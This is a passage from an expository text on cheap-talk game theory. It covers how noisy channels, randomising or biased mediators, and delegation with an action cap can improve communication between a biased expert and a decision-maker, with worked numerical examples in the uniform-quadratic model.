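When the bias is small, too much noise does harm. Whenever the channel replaces a message, the decision-maker learns nothing about the state, so her overall loss is at least ε/12 even if she learns everything the rest of the time. At b = 0.01, noise above 4% therefore always leaves her worse off than plain talk. At b = 0.1, the same is true of noise above 37%.

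The useful range is probably much narrower, but its exact limit is unknown. At b = 0.1, the front-loaded arrangement with three groups beats plain talk as long as the noise stays below about 2.5%. Other codes work better under heavy noise. At about 9.5% noise, the three-group arrangement gives a loss of 0.0373, while an equilibrium with infinitely many groups, which get smaller towards 0, gives a loss of 0.0311. Blume and colleagues could not find the best equilibrium for an arbitrary noise level.

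The upward pull is clearest in their construction for still heavier noise. If ε is greater than 2b, there is an equilibrium in which an expert who sees a state near the bottom of the range sends a different message for each state. The code makes the decision-maker doubt each of these messages just enough to reply with θ + b, the action the expert wants, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. She still never learns the state for certain, because any message could be an error.

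A decision-maker who sets the noise level in advance also needs a good estimate of the bias. Suppose she sets it at one in 126 for a bias of 0.1, and the bias turns out to be 0.12. Her loss under the front-loaded arrangement is then 0.0353, slightly more than the 0.0352 under plain talk. The difference is small, but the gain she hoped for was also small.

### Lost messages

A channel that sometimes loses messages, like the pigeon, works just as well as one that replaces them at random, and it doesn't need an infinite supply of messages. The expert says nothing when the state is in the lowest group and sends a clear message otherwise. Any message that arrives must be genuine. If nothing arrives, the decision-maker has to consider both that the expert chose to stay silent and that his message got lost.

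For example, let b = 0.3, a bias at which plain talk conveys nothing, and let the channel lose 7 messages in 52, or about 13.5%. The expert speaks only if the state is above 2/15, or 0.133. When his message arrives, the decision-maker chooses 0.567, the midpoint of the states above that cutoff. She hears nothing a quarter of the time. In a little over half of these cases the state is below 0.133, and in the rest it is higher but the message was lost. The average state when she hears nothing is 0.3, so she chooses that. An expert who sees a state of 0.133 wants 0.433, which is halfway between the two actions, so he is indifferent between them. The decision-maker's expected loss is 0.07.

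Austen-Smith's expert benefits from the same kind of doubt, because his silence may mean that he has done no research. A lossy channel has a practical advantage, since an expert who sends a message doesn't have to prove that he is informed.

The benefit of noise doesn't depend on the expert's dislike of risk. Blume and colleagues show that noise can still help both sides when their losses rise in proportion to the size of an error rather than to its square. Squared losses help a little, because a decision-maker who fears large errors moves her reply further towards the middle when she doubts a message.

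### Noise that depends on the message

So far the error rate has been the same for every message, and somebody had to set it at the right level. In practice some messages are more reliable than others. A short answer to a standard question may nearly always be understood, while a long technical explanation is often misunderstood.

Blume and colleagues therefore let the error rate vary smoothly from one message to another. If the rate is exactly 1/126 for some message, the expert and the decision maker can get as close as they like to a loss of 0.0300 at b = 0.1. The expert picks two messages whose error rates are very close to 1/126 and reserves them for the middle and high states. He uses all the other messages, however unreliable, for the lowest states. An error in one of these nearly always turns it into another of them, which does no damage because the decision maker answers them all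 with the same action.

He has to send each low message with a frequency proportional to 1/(1 − e), where e is its error rate, so that she has equal reason to doubt all of them. For example, he sends a message that fails half the time twice as often as one that never fails. If he used them all equally often, a very unreliable one would arrive intact less often, and she would be more suspicious of it than of the rest.

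In this version, the expert's choice of messages determines the noise level, so nobody has to control it. But the parties need a shared understanding of a rather elaborate code. The result also assumes that when an error occurs, the message that arrives is completely random. Blume and colleagues leave open the case of a different kind of noise, such as a misunderstanding that turns "very high" into "high".

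### Fewer or shorter messages

A limit on how much the expert may say is easier to put into practice. The decision-maker might accept only a grade from one to five, or a one-page report. This also makes communication less precise, but its effects are quite different from those of noise.

In the uniform-quadratic model, limiting the number of messages never improves plain talk. Any equilibrium that uses two messages is still available when the expert has a thousand, because the decision-maker can treat the extra messages as synonyms for those two. A limit can therefore only remove equilibria. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that equilibria with more intervals are better for both parties, so the ones a limit removes are the best ones. At b = 0.05, for example, the expert can use three messages in equilibrium. If he were allowed only two, the decision-maker's loss would rise from 0.0159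 to 0.0233.

Asking the expert for a grade from one to five does not work as well as the five-group scheme that limited his knowledge. An expert who knows the exact state will exaggerate his grade whenever the state is near a boundary. At b = 0.1, his grades convey in equilibrium only whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the loss is again 0.0308. Limiting the length of his reports has the same result, because it only reduces the number of distinct messages, and at this bias a single yes or no is enough to convey everything he can credibly say.

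*Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) similarly contrasts noise with a finite set of messages. With finitely many messages, even parties who want the same thing cannot describe infinitely many states exactly. Noise also rules out perfect communication, but it can make both sides better off when their interests differ.

Limiting the number of messages can also remove the benefit of noise. At b = 0.1, the gain came from a third message. With only two messages, and with errors falling on "low", even a little noise pushes the cut-off above 0.3 and increases the loss. Blume and colleagues report a more general finding by Ganguly and Ray about mediators who accept N messages and give N recommendations. When the bias is below a level that depends on N, no such mediator can improve on plain talk with N intervals.

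Even an unbiased expert needs plenty of messages when the channel is noisy. Suppose there are 101 evenly spaced states from 0 to 1, with exactly one message for each, and the channel replaces 5% of messages at random. The decision-maker's replies to the two lowest messages are then 0.025 and 0.0345. An expert who sees a state of 0.01 would send the lowest message, because the reply to it is closer to the true state. Reporting each state honestly with its own message is therefore an equilibrium only if the channel replaces at most 1/99 of messages. With many more messages than states, most errors would produce a message that the expert never sends, so the decision-maker would trust the messages the expert does send, and honest reporting would again be an equilibrium.

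*The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) shows that a brief conversation can be as good for the decision-maker as a long discussion, a noisy channel or a mediator. A conversation is brief in this sense if it consists of one message sent directly to her, however detailed. This is enough, for example, when the expert's bias rises linearly with the state and is zero in at least one state, where the two sides agree.

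For example, suppose the expert wants 1.2θ instead of θ + 0.1. His average bias is still 0.1, but it is zero when the state is 0 and rises to 0.2 when the state is 1. Plain talk now has an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, whose cut-offs are 0.42, 0.18, 0.07 and so on towards 0, each about 42% of the one before. When the state is 0.42, the expert wants 0.504, halfway between the actions on either side, 0.298 and 0.710. The decision-maker's loss is 0.0175, a little over half of what plain talk gives her when the bias is 0.1 in every state, and no noisy channel could lower it. Limiting the number of messages would raise her loss, because the equilibrium relies on ever finer distinctions near 0, where the two agree.

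## The case for a mediator who garbles the advice

A mediator hears the expert's report before passing it on, so he can follow a rule that garbles some reports and leaves others intact. A noisy channel can't do this because its errors don't depend on what the report says. In the uniform-quadratic model, this extra freedom doesn't reduce the loss, because the best noisy channel already achieves b(1 − b)/3, the lowest loss possible with any mediator. But the theory of mediation explains why the loss can't be lower, and a go-between who can keep a confidence is more familiar than a channel with a carefully chosen error rate.

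### A truthful report and a recommendation worth following

A mediator might meet the expert once or shuttle between the expert and the decision-maker for a week, and he might question the decision-maker as well. The revelation principle, which Myerson stated in a general form in 1982, makes it unnecessary to study all these procedures separately. As *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) summarises it, a very simple procedure can achieve anything a complicated one can. The expert privately reports the state, and the mediator recommends an action. The rule that connects the report to the recommendation must make it best for the expert to tell the truth and best for the decision-maker to follow the recommendation.

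To see why, take any equilibrium of a complicated procedure. A mediator could ask the expert for the state, work out in private how everyone would have behaved in that state, and tell the decision-maker only the action she would have taken. If the expert lies, he gets what he would have got in the original procedure by behaving as if the state were different, which he had no reason to do. The decision-maker knows less than she would have known in the original procedure, but the recommended action is still her best choice because it would have been best in every course of events that leads to it.

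An outcome that meets both conditions is a communication equilibrium. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible*, attribute the concept to Myerson and to Forges's 1986 work. When the same people both report and act, the rule must also deter anyone from lying to the mediator and then ignoring his recommendation. Here the expert only reports and the decision-maker only acts, so the two conditions can be checked separately.

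A mediator could replace the carrier pigeon. He asks the expert whether the state is A or B. If the answer is B, he recommends the compromise Y. If it is A, he tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend X or Y. When there are finitely many states and actions, linear programming can find the best such rule, and Myerson wrote a spreadsheet that does this for discrete versions of the Crawford–Sobel model.

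### Why the mediator has to randomise

If the mediator's rule involves no randomness, the expert knows which recommendation each report will produce, so he is in effect choosing the recommendation. The decision-maker follows it because it equals the average of the states in which the expert would choose it. This is equivalent to plain talk without a mediator, with the recommendations serving as messages. A mediator who withholds part of the report does no better, because the expert could have left that part out himself. Goltsman and colleagues conclude that a mediator who only relays or censors reports has no value here. They add that censoring can be useful when both sides have private information, since only the mediator then knows enough to decide what to leave out.

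The mediator doesn't have to supply the randomness himself. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997) shows that he can use a fixed rule to choose his public announcements if every party sends him a private message first. Suppose he needs to garble a report with a probability of 7 in 52. The expert and the decision-maker each privately send him a random number from 1 to 52. He adds the two, subtracts 52 if the total is above 52, and garbles the report if the result is 7 or less. Neither side can change the odds, because the other's number is random. The decision-maker doesn't have to trust the mediator to randomize, but she still has to trust him to add correctly and to keep the expert's report to himself.

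### The lowest loss a mediator can achieve

Let L be the decision-maker's loss and L₀ the expected loss of an expert who sees the lowest state, 0. Goltsman and colleagues prove that under any rule that satisfies both conditions,

L = [b(1 − b) + L₀]/3.

(They write it in terms of payoffs, which are losses with the sign reversed.) The proof takes three steps.

The first uses the decision-maker's willingness to follow. Each recommendation y must equal the average state among the cases in which she hears it. The recommendations therefore average 1/2, and their covariance with the state equals their own variance, v. Her loss is the part of the state's variance that the recommendations leave unexplained:

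L = 1/12 − v.

The second step uses the expert's honesty. Let K(θ) be his expected loss in state θ, and ȳ(θ) the average recommendation that follows an honest report of θ. If the state rises slightly, his ideal action rises by the same amount. Changing his report would make no difference to a first approximation, because the honest report was already the best one. His loss therefore changes only because his ideal action has moved, at the rate

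K′(θ) = −2[ȳ(θ) − θ − b].

A change at θ carries over to every state above it, so it gets the weight 1 − θ in the average over all states. That average is

E[K(θ)] = L₀ − 2∫₀¹ (1 − θ)[ȳ(θ) − θ − b] dθ = L₀ + b + 2v − 1/6,

where the last expression uses the averages from the first step.

The expert's average loss is L + b², as it is whenever the decision-maker responds optimally to what she hears. Setting the two expressions equal and replacing v with 1/12 − L gives L + b² = L₀ + b − 2L, which rearranges to the formula.

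Since L₀ cannot be negative, no mediator can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches this bound exactly when the expert who sees state 0 is certain to get his favourite action, b. Goltsman and colleagues compare the result to the revenue equivalence theorem in auction theory, under which a seller's revenue depends only on who gets the object and on the expected payoff of a bidder with the lowest possible valuation. With mediation, the decision-maker's loss depends on even less, only on how the rule treats the expert who sees state 0.

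The formula also applies to plain talk, which is a special case of mediation. At b = 0.1, the split at 0.3 gives the lowest-state expert an action of 0.15 when he wants 0.1. His loss is 0.0025, and the decision-maker's is (0.09 + 0.0025)/3, or 0.0308. A mediator or a noisy channel can reduce the decision-maker's loss by at most a third of 0.0025, which is why noise gained so little at this bias. At a bias of 1/8, the lowest action under plain talk is also 1/8, so neither can reduce the loss at all. The same is true at 1/18, 1/32 and the other exceptions. At a bias of 1/4, the expert conveys nothing under plain talk and the lowest-state expert gets 1/2, twice what he wants, so the possible reduction is largest.

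It also follows from the formula that mediation stops working at a bias of 1/2. An honest expert's average recommendation can't fall as the state rises, so in state 0 it is at most the overall average, 1/2. If b is above 1/2, the expert in state 0 therefore misses his ideal action by at least b − 1/2 on average. Substituting (b − 1/2)² for L₀ in the formula gives the decision-maker a loss of at least 1/12, which is her loss without any advice.

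### A rule that achieves it

Goltsman and colleagues show that a rule equivalent to the noisy channel of Blume and colleagues is optimal for every bias below 1/2. Let N be the whole number for which 1/(2N²) ≤ b < 1/(2(N − 1)²). The mediator divides the states into N groups, with cut-offs at

θᵢ = 2bi² − (2bN² − 1)(2i − 1)/(2N − 1), for i = 1 to N − 1.

If the expert reports a state in the lowest group, the mediator recommends b. For a report in any other group, the mediator recommends that group's midpoint with probability 1 − μ and b with probability μ. The mediator sets μ so that the average state, given a recommendation of b, equals b.

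For a bias b from 1/8 up to 1/2, there are only two groups. The cut-off is (1 − 2b)/3, the high recommendation is (2 − b)/3, and the garbling probability μ is (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)). As the bias approaches 1/2, the cut-off shrinks to 0, both recommendations approach 1/2, and μ rises to 1/4.

For example, plain talk fails when b = 0.3. The mediator then uses a cut-off of 2/15 (about 0.133) and two recommendations, 0.30 and 0.567. If the expert reports a state below the cut-off, the mediator always recommends 0.30. If he reports a higher state, the mediator recommends 0.567 with probability 45/52 and 0.30 with probability 7/52.

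The cut-off, the two actions and the odds are the same as with the channel that lost 7 messages in 52. Each recommendation again equals the average of the states that lead to it, so the decision-maker can't do better than to follow it.

The expert has no reason to lie either. Below the cut-off he prefers 0.30, and an honest report guarantees it. Above the cut-off he prefers 0.567, and an honest report gives him a 45/52 chance of it. No other report gives him a better chance.

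The recommendations have a variance of 0.0133, so the decision-maker's loss is 0.0833 − 0.0133 = 0.07. The expert's loss falls from 0.1733 with no communication to 0.16. If the mediator told her which recommendations he had garbled, she would act on the truth, and experts who see states just below the cut-off would start reporting high states.

The mediator doesn't have to know the bias precisely. Suppose he sets his garbling probability for a bias of 0.3 and the true bias is 0.35. Once the expert and the decision-maker have adjusted to the true bias, the cut-off is about 0.089 and her loss is 0.0759, compared with 0.0758 under the best possible rule for that bias.

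There is usually a continuum of optimal rules, because tossing a coin between two of them and keeping the result secret gives another. To test whether a proposed rule is optimal, it is enough to check that it satisfies the two conditions and that the expert who sees state 0 always gets b.

### An expert who already knows the state

Before he learns the state, the expert welcomes this mediator as much as the decision-maker does, but he may not once he has learned it. At b = 0.3, an expert who sees a state of 0.2 wants an action of 0.5, which the decision-maker would choose without any advice. With the mediator, she chooses either 0.30 or 0.567. Experts who see states between 0.1 and 0.35, a quarter of the range, would prefer to have no mediator.

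They still can't gain by refusing to take part if everyone else accepts. The decision-maker would infer from a refusal that the state is between 0.1 and 0.35 and choose 0.225, which is worse for every one of them than what the mediator offers.

Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, studies the same problem with only two possible states. There is no equilibrium in which the expert accepts a mediator in only one state, because his choice would reveal the state. There is always an equilibrium in which he accepts in both, supported by the decision-maker's suspicion that anyone who refuses is the type with a reason to lie. That suspicion is hard to defend if mediation harms the expert in both states, because he could credibly say that he is refusing for that reason. Salamanca therefore predicts refusal when the conflict of interest is large.

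### Mediators with interests of their own

The rule for b = 0.3 requires the mediator to misreport about one in seven high states. If nothing binds him to the rule, a mediator who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants would instead pass on every high report, because 0.567 is the best action for her once he has heard one. The expert would foresee this, so the mediator would add nothing to plain talk, which conveys no information at this bias. Such a mediator is therefore of little use unless he can commit to a rule.

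A mediator biased in the opposite direction from the expert can help the decision-maker without committing in advance to a rule for garbling the advice. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one.

In the example, suppose the mediator's ideal action is always 0.133 below the decision-maker's. When he hears that the state is high, his ideal action is 0.567 − 0.133 = 0.433. This is halfway between the two recommendations, so he is indifferent between them and willing to say "low" 7 times in 52. When he hears that the state is low, he strictly prefers to say "low". The expert and the decision-maker face the same odds as before, and the loss is again 0.07.

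The mediator's opposing bias doesn't have to be one exact size. If the mediator's ideal action is 0.1 below the decision-maker's, there is an equilibrium in which the expert's cut-off is 0.2, the decision-maker's two actions are 0.4 and 0.6, and the mediator turns three in eight high reports into low ones. The decision-maker's loss is then 0.0733. The greater difficulty is that an indifferent mediator has no positive reason to garble at exactly the required rate.

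*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies the idea to a minister who receives a junior official's reports through a senior official. In its model, the senior official filters the reports for his own ends, and if the two officials' biases are opposed, this makes the junior more candid.

This kind of mediator has to be willing to randomise his answers. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies messages that pass through a chain of self-interested intermediaries. If nobody randomises, the chain can never convey more than direct talk does, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. With randomisation, the chain can convey more and the order can matter.

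Ivanov also showed that a mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert can't help if his bias is smaller than the expert's. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert*, found that such a mediator can sometimes help if his bias is larger. In their model the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the decision-maker can't be sure what the mediator wants.

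For example, suppose the expert's bias is 0.55. The mediator has no bias with probability 0.8 and a bias of 1 otherwise, and only the mediator knows which. Under plain talk, the expert can convey at most whether the state is 0, and the decision-maker's loss is 0.5. With the mediator, the expert reports "0", "1" or "2 or 3". An unbiased mediator passes the report on unchanged, while a biased one changes "0" to "1" and "1" to "2 or 3". The decision-maker allows for these changes and responds to the three messages with 0, 0.8 and 2.36, respectively.

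An expert who sees state 0 wants 0.55, so he would exaggerate if he were sure to get 0.8. But if he says "1", the mediator has a one-in-five chance of exaggerating further, which would make the action 2.36. He therefore tells the truth, and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.267. Each type of mediator distorts predictably, but the expert doesn't know which type he faces, and for him this uncertainty works like noise. Mechtenberg and Münster find no benefit when the expert's bias is above 1, where plain talk conveys nothing.

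The best bias for a mediator also depends on what the expert can commit to. *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) studies an expert who chooses how to investigate the state, rather than one who only talks. A mediator never benefits this expert but may benefit the decision-maker. The decision-maker gains from a mediator who wants to reveal more than the expert does, but less than everything.

### Mediators who work for one side

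A mediator can also take sides while keeping to a published rule, by choosing the rule that is best on average for the side he serves. In the uniform-quadratic model, both sides would want the same rule, because the expert's average loss is always the decision-maker's plus b².

In Salamanca's two-state model, it can matter a great deal which side the mediator serves. If the expert is likely to be in the state where he wants to lie, no mediator can help. If that state is unlikely and the conflict of interest is mild, mediators for either side choose the same rule. If it is unlikely and the conflict is severe, any disclosure harms the expert on average, so a mediator who serves him says nothing, while one who serves the decision-maker can still convey useful information. Salamanca relates this to a statistical study of civil wars. Svensson (2007) found that mediators who favoured the government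 helped to bring about agreements, but mediators who favoured the rebels had no significant effect. The rebels are the informed side here, since they know how long they can fight.

In 2003, Kydd instead concluded that only biased mediators are effective. His mediator wants peace, can't commit to a rule, and knows from the start how determined each side is. An impartial mediator of this kind would say whatever made a settlement more likely, so nobody would believe him. Salamanca objects that mediators usually learn about the two sides by talking to them, and that a mediator who commits to a rule doesn't have this credibility problem.

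In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2026) ask how much a mediator can help an expert whose payoff depends on the action but not on the state, such as a seller who wants to sell as many units as possible. They compare mediation with plain talk and with Bayesian persuasion, in which the mediator can check the true state instead of relying on the expert's report.

In the main example, a seller knows whether a product suits general users or specialists. The buyers are two general users and one specialist, who all hear the same public message. The product is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to the others, and the price is 1/3, so each buys if the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. Suppose the chance that it suits specialists is 1/4. With no further information, only the general users buy, and the seller sells two units. Plain talk can't improve on this, because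 every message must lead to the same sales. Otherwise the seller would always send the one that sold more.

A platform that serves the seller can raise average sales to 2.5. If the seller reports a general product, the platform publishes that report half the time and an ambiguous message the other half. If he reports a specialist product, the platform publishes that report a quarter of the time and the ambiguous message the rest of the time. After the ambiguous message, the chance that the product suits specialists is 1/3, so all three buy.

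The seller's own platform publishes "specialist", even though that message sells only one unit, because doing so keeps him honest. Each report leads to average sales of 2.5, so he has no reason to lie. If the platform always published the ambiguous message when he reported a specialist product, that report would sell three units every time, and he would make it whether or not it was true. A platform that could inspect the product would not depend on his report and could raise average sales to 2.75.

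The buyers also do slightly better than they would with no information. The specialist's expected gain rises from 0 to 0.042, and each general user's rises from 0.417 to 0.438.

Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator who can't check the expert's claims never fully closes the gap between plain talk and persuasion. He can close part of it only if some messages would hurt the expert enough to offset the ones that help the expert. In the example, mediation is useless when the chance of a specialist product is above 2/3. The specialist then buys anyway, and no message can reduce sales below one unit, so the platform has no harmful messages to offset the helpful ones.

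### Mediation beyond the common model

The limit of 1/2 on the bias is specific to the uniform-quadratic model. Goltsman and colleagues extend some of their results on mediation to certain other distributions of the state. In *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, Ivanov (2014) gives a more general condition under which a mediator leaves the decision-maker better off than she would be without information. He uses it to find other cases in which mediation helps her even though plain talk conveys nothing.

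Dai and Merotto consider several informed parties who also act, such as competing firms that set prices. Each firm reports its private information to a mediator, who then recommends a price to each. A firm always wants its rivals to charge more, so it's tempted to report whatever would raise their prices.

The outcome depends on what the firms know. If each knows only its own costs, no mediator can convey any information, however the costs are distributed. A low-cost firm earns more on every sale, so it gains most when its rivals charge high prices. Honest reporting therefore requires rivals to charge more when a firm reports low costs. But a low-cost firm also charges less, and rivals who expect low prices want to lower their own.

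If each firm instead knows the demand for its own product, mediation can work. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals on average, but the mediator can compensate it with information. When all the firms report demand below some level, he sometimes tells them so, which helps them set their prices. This compensation is large enough only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The expert in the uniform-quadratic model can't be compensated this way, because he already knows the state and has no action of his own to choose.

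In these pricing games, every firm, whatever it knows, does at least as well with an informative mediator as without one, but customers may be worse off. Dai and Merotto mention RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, as the kind of intermediary that concerns regulators.

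## The case for committing to a decision rule

At a bias of 0.3, the mediator turned about one in seven high reports into low recommendations. This made the decision-maker willing to choose 0.30 after a low recommendation, although the average low state is only 0.067. If she can bind herself, she doesn't need the mediator, because she can promise to choose 0.30 when the expert reports a state below 0.133 and 0.567 when he reports a higher one. The expert compares the same two actions as before, so he is still honest, but she now chooses 0.567 after every high report. Her loss falls from 0.07 to 0.0617, and other rules reduce it further.

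Committing to a decision rule is called arbitration. The arbitrator or the decision-maker can apply the rule with the same result, as long as the decision-maker can't depart from it. She could bind herself to follow any mediator's recommendations, so the best binding rule is never worse than the best mediator.

### A rule is a menu

Suppose the decision-maker publishes a rule that assigns one action to each report. The expert will send whichever report leads to the action he likes best, so she could equally well show him a list of the actions and let him choose. Designing a rule without randomness is therefore equivalent to deciding which actions to put on the list.

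Bengt Holmström made this point in work from 1977 and 1984 that founded the theory of delegation. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that a best menu exists but didn't work out what it contains. Melumad and Shibano worked that out in 1991 for evenly distributed states. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek characterise the best menu more generally and find that it is an unbroken range of actions when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

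### Letting the expert decide everything

The simplest menu contains every possible action, which leaves the decision-maker with a loss of b². In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that this full delegation beats communication unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the uniform-quadratic model, delegation beats plain talk whenever plain talk conveys any information. The loss from delegation is b², where b is the expert's bias. With two intervals, the loss from plain talk is 1/48 + b². With three or more, the part of the loss that comes from their unequal lengths is greater than b² on its own. If plain talk conveys nothing, its loss is 1/12, so delegation is still better when b is below about 0.289.

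The advantage is greatest in relative terms when the bias is small. Plain talk then loses about b/3, while delegation loses only b².

Dessein also finds cases in which the decision-maker does best to delegate to an intermediary. For example, at b = 0.3 she would rather decide without advice than let the expert decide, since her loss would be 0.0833 instead of 0.09. But she can do better by delegating to someone with a bias of 0.15, who listens to the expert and then decides freely. The expert's bias relative to this person is only 0.15, small enough for plain talk with two intervals. Her loss is then 0.0433 from imprecise communication plus 0.0225 from the intermediary's own bias, or 0.0658 in total.

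Dessein finds that keeping a right to veto the expert's choice usually leaves the decision maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who may face a veto has to consider what his choice reveals, a concern that delegation is meant to remove.

### The best rule is a cap

An expert with complete freedom sometimes chooses actions above 1, which are too high for the decision-maker in every state. She can prevent this by setting a cap c on the action. The expert then chooses θ + b in states below c − b and c in all higher states. Her loss is

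b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the states in which the expert would like to go higher run from 1 − 2b to 1, and their average is exactly 1 − b. The decision-maker therefore gets the action she would have chosen if she knew only that the state was in this range. Her loss is b² in each of the lower states, which have a total probability of 1 − 2b, and the upper range adds (2b)³/12. The total is

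b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 if the expert has complete freedom. The formula holds up to b = 1/2, where the cap is 1/2 and the expert has no influence.

| Bias b | Loss with plain talk | Loss if the expert decides freely | Cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
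| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.7 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.6 | 0.0747 |

The expert also does well. His loss at b = 0.1 is 0.0027, compared with 0.0408 under plain talk, because he gets exactly what he wants in 80% of states. The cap doesn't have to be exact, since a cap of 0.9 is still almost ideal if the bias turns out to be 0.12.

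The decision-maker would not do better by removing some of the actions below the cap, even though the expert's choices there are all b higher than she would like. If she removes a stretch of length g from the middle of the menu, an expert who wanted an action in the lower half of the gap takes the one at its bottom edge, and an expert who wanted an action in the upper half takes the one at its top edge. The average action stays the same, but the choices become less accurate, which adds g³/12 to her loss. A minimum action would not help her either, because the expert already chooses too high.

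Many firms have rules of this kind. Alonso and Matouschek mention firms in which division managers can approve investment projects up to a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones. In their model, a cap is best whenever F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises with the state θ, where F(θ) is the probability that the state is no higher than θ and f is the probability density. A uniform distribution always meets this condition. In the published version of *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) report that a cap is best for any smooth distribution if the bias is small.

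The decision-maker should ignore the expert if that sum falls throughout the range. This can happen when low states are much more common than high ones. Under the cap, she accepts decisions that are too high by b in low states to get good decisions in higher ones, which isn't worthwhile if higher states rarely occur. For example, if the states follow an exponential distribution cut off at 1, with scale parameter β, the cap is best when the bias is at most β, and ignoring the expert is best when it is greater.

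### Why the best rule is not random

Goltsman and colleagues proved that adding randomness to a binding rule does not help the decision-maker. A mediator needs randomness to give the expert a higher action in low states, but a binding rule can give him that action directly. The question had been open because earlier work considered only rules without randomness, and an expert who dislikes risk might accept a lower average action if the rule made higher actions riskier.

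If b = 0.1 and she wants to lower the average action by 0.02 in every state below 0.5, her squared error there would fall from 0.01 to 0.0064, a gain of 0.0018 averaged over all states. But the expert would get an average action 0.02 below the one he wants, so he would exaggerate. To deter him, the rule has to make higher reports riskier. The variance of the action has to rise by 0.04 for each unit of the reported state, so it reaches 0.02 at a state of 0.5.

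The variance can't fall back to zero above 0.5, because an expert who saw a state just below 0.5 would then report one just above it and get nearly his ideal action without risk. So it must stay at 0.02 or more in all the higher states, even though the average action there hasn't improved. The decision-maker would lose 0.005 from the variance in the lower half of the range and at least 0.01 in the upper half, a total of at least 0.015, for a gain of 0.0018.

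Lowering the average action by δ in all states below some level t produces a gain of (2b − δ)δt and a loss of at least (2 − t)δt. The loss is always greater when the bias b is at most 1/2. Goltsman and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, and their proof covers every possible random rule.

The result depends on how much each side dislikes risk. At b = 0.1, such a change could help in this calculation only if variance mattered less than a sixth as much to the decision-maker as to the expert. Kovac and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, independently show that the best rule isn't random when both sides have squared losses and the distribution and the bias meet a regularity condition. An earlier version, Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), also gives an example without these restrictions in which random rules do strictly better and come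 as close as one likes to the ideal outcome.

### The temptation to revise

All these figures assume that the decision-maker keeps her promise, which is hard because the expert's choice reveals what she wanted to know. If his bias is 0.1 and he chooses 0.6, the state must be 0.5, and she would like to lower the action to 0.5. She would want to lower the action he chooses in 80% of cases, and is content to leave it alone only when he chooses the cap of 0.9.

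If the expert expects her to lower his choices, he will exaggerate, and they will be back to plain talk, where the loss is 0.0308 instead of 0.0087. She must therefore commit to letting a decision stand even when both of them know she would prefer a different one. Alonso and Matouschek quote Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's remark that decision rights in a firm are "loaned, not owned", since the owners can always overrule their employees.

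A decision-maker who can't bind herself legally may still keep her word to protect her reputation. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, she makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, each time with a new expert. The state becomes public after each decision, and if she ever breaks the rule, all later experts treat her as they would under plain talk. At b = 0.1, breaking the rule once by lowering an action raises her payoff by 0.01 but reduces her payoff from every later decision by 0.0222. She keeps her promise if she values each decision at least 31% as much as the one before it.

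Reputation works best when the decision maker and the expert nearly agree. At a bias of b = 0.01, the decision maker keeps her promise even if she values the next decision only 3% as much as the current one, because she would gain little by revising and lose a great deal of information. At b = 0.4, she must value the next decision at least 95% as much.

If the temptation is too strong for her to keep to the cap, a weaker promise may still help. Suppose experts trust her to choose an action up to 0.05 higher than she would like. With b = 0.1, she can add 0.05 to every reply she would give under plain talk. The expert then behaves as if his bias were only 0.05, so he can use three intervals instead of two. Her total loss is 0.0184, with 0.0159 from imprecise communication and 0.0025 from the higher replies. Alonso and Matouschek show that when she can't resist a temptation of size b, the expert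 never reveals the exact state, and the best she can do is offer him a menu of separate options. They compare this to a business school dean who lets a department make only two junior job offers or one senior offer.

### Ruling actions out in advance

Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal limited authority for principal*, study a promise that is easier to enforce. The decision-maker rules out certain actions before hearing the expert and chooses freely among the rest afterward. An outsider can check whether she took a forbidden action without knowing what the expert told her. In their example, a university must either grant a lecturer tenure or dismiss them at the end of a probationary period. It can't defer the decision or offer higher pay without tenure, but it doesn't have to follow the department's recommendation.

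Suppose the expert's bias is b = 0.3 and the decision maker rules out every action except 0.34 and 0.66. The expert recommends 0.34 if the state is below 0.2 and 0.66 otherwise. She follows both recommendations without having promised to. After a low recommendation her ideal action is 0.1, the average of the low states, and 0.34 is the closer of the two remaining actions. After a high recommendation her ideal is 0.6, so she chooses 0.66. Her loss is 0.0577, and the best binding rule would reduce it only to 0.0540.

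The gaps between the actions keep the decision maker from revising, so this method can't offer the expert a continuous range. At b = 0.1, she can keep the five actions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.0113. That is slightly worse than letting the expert decide freely, but she keeps control of the decision.

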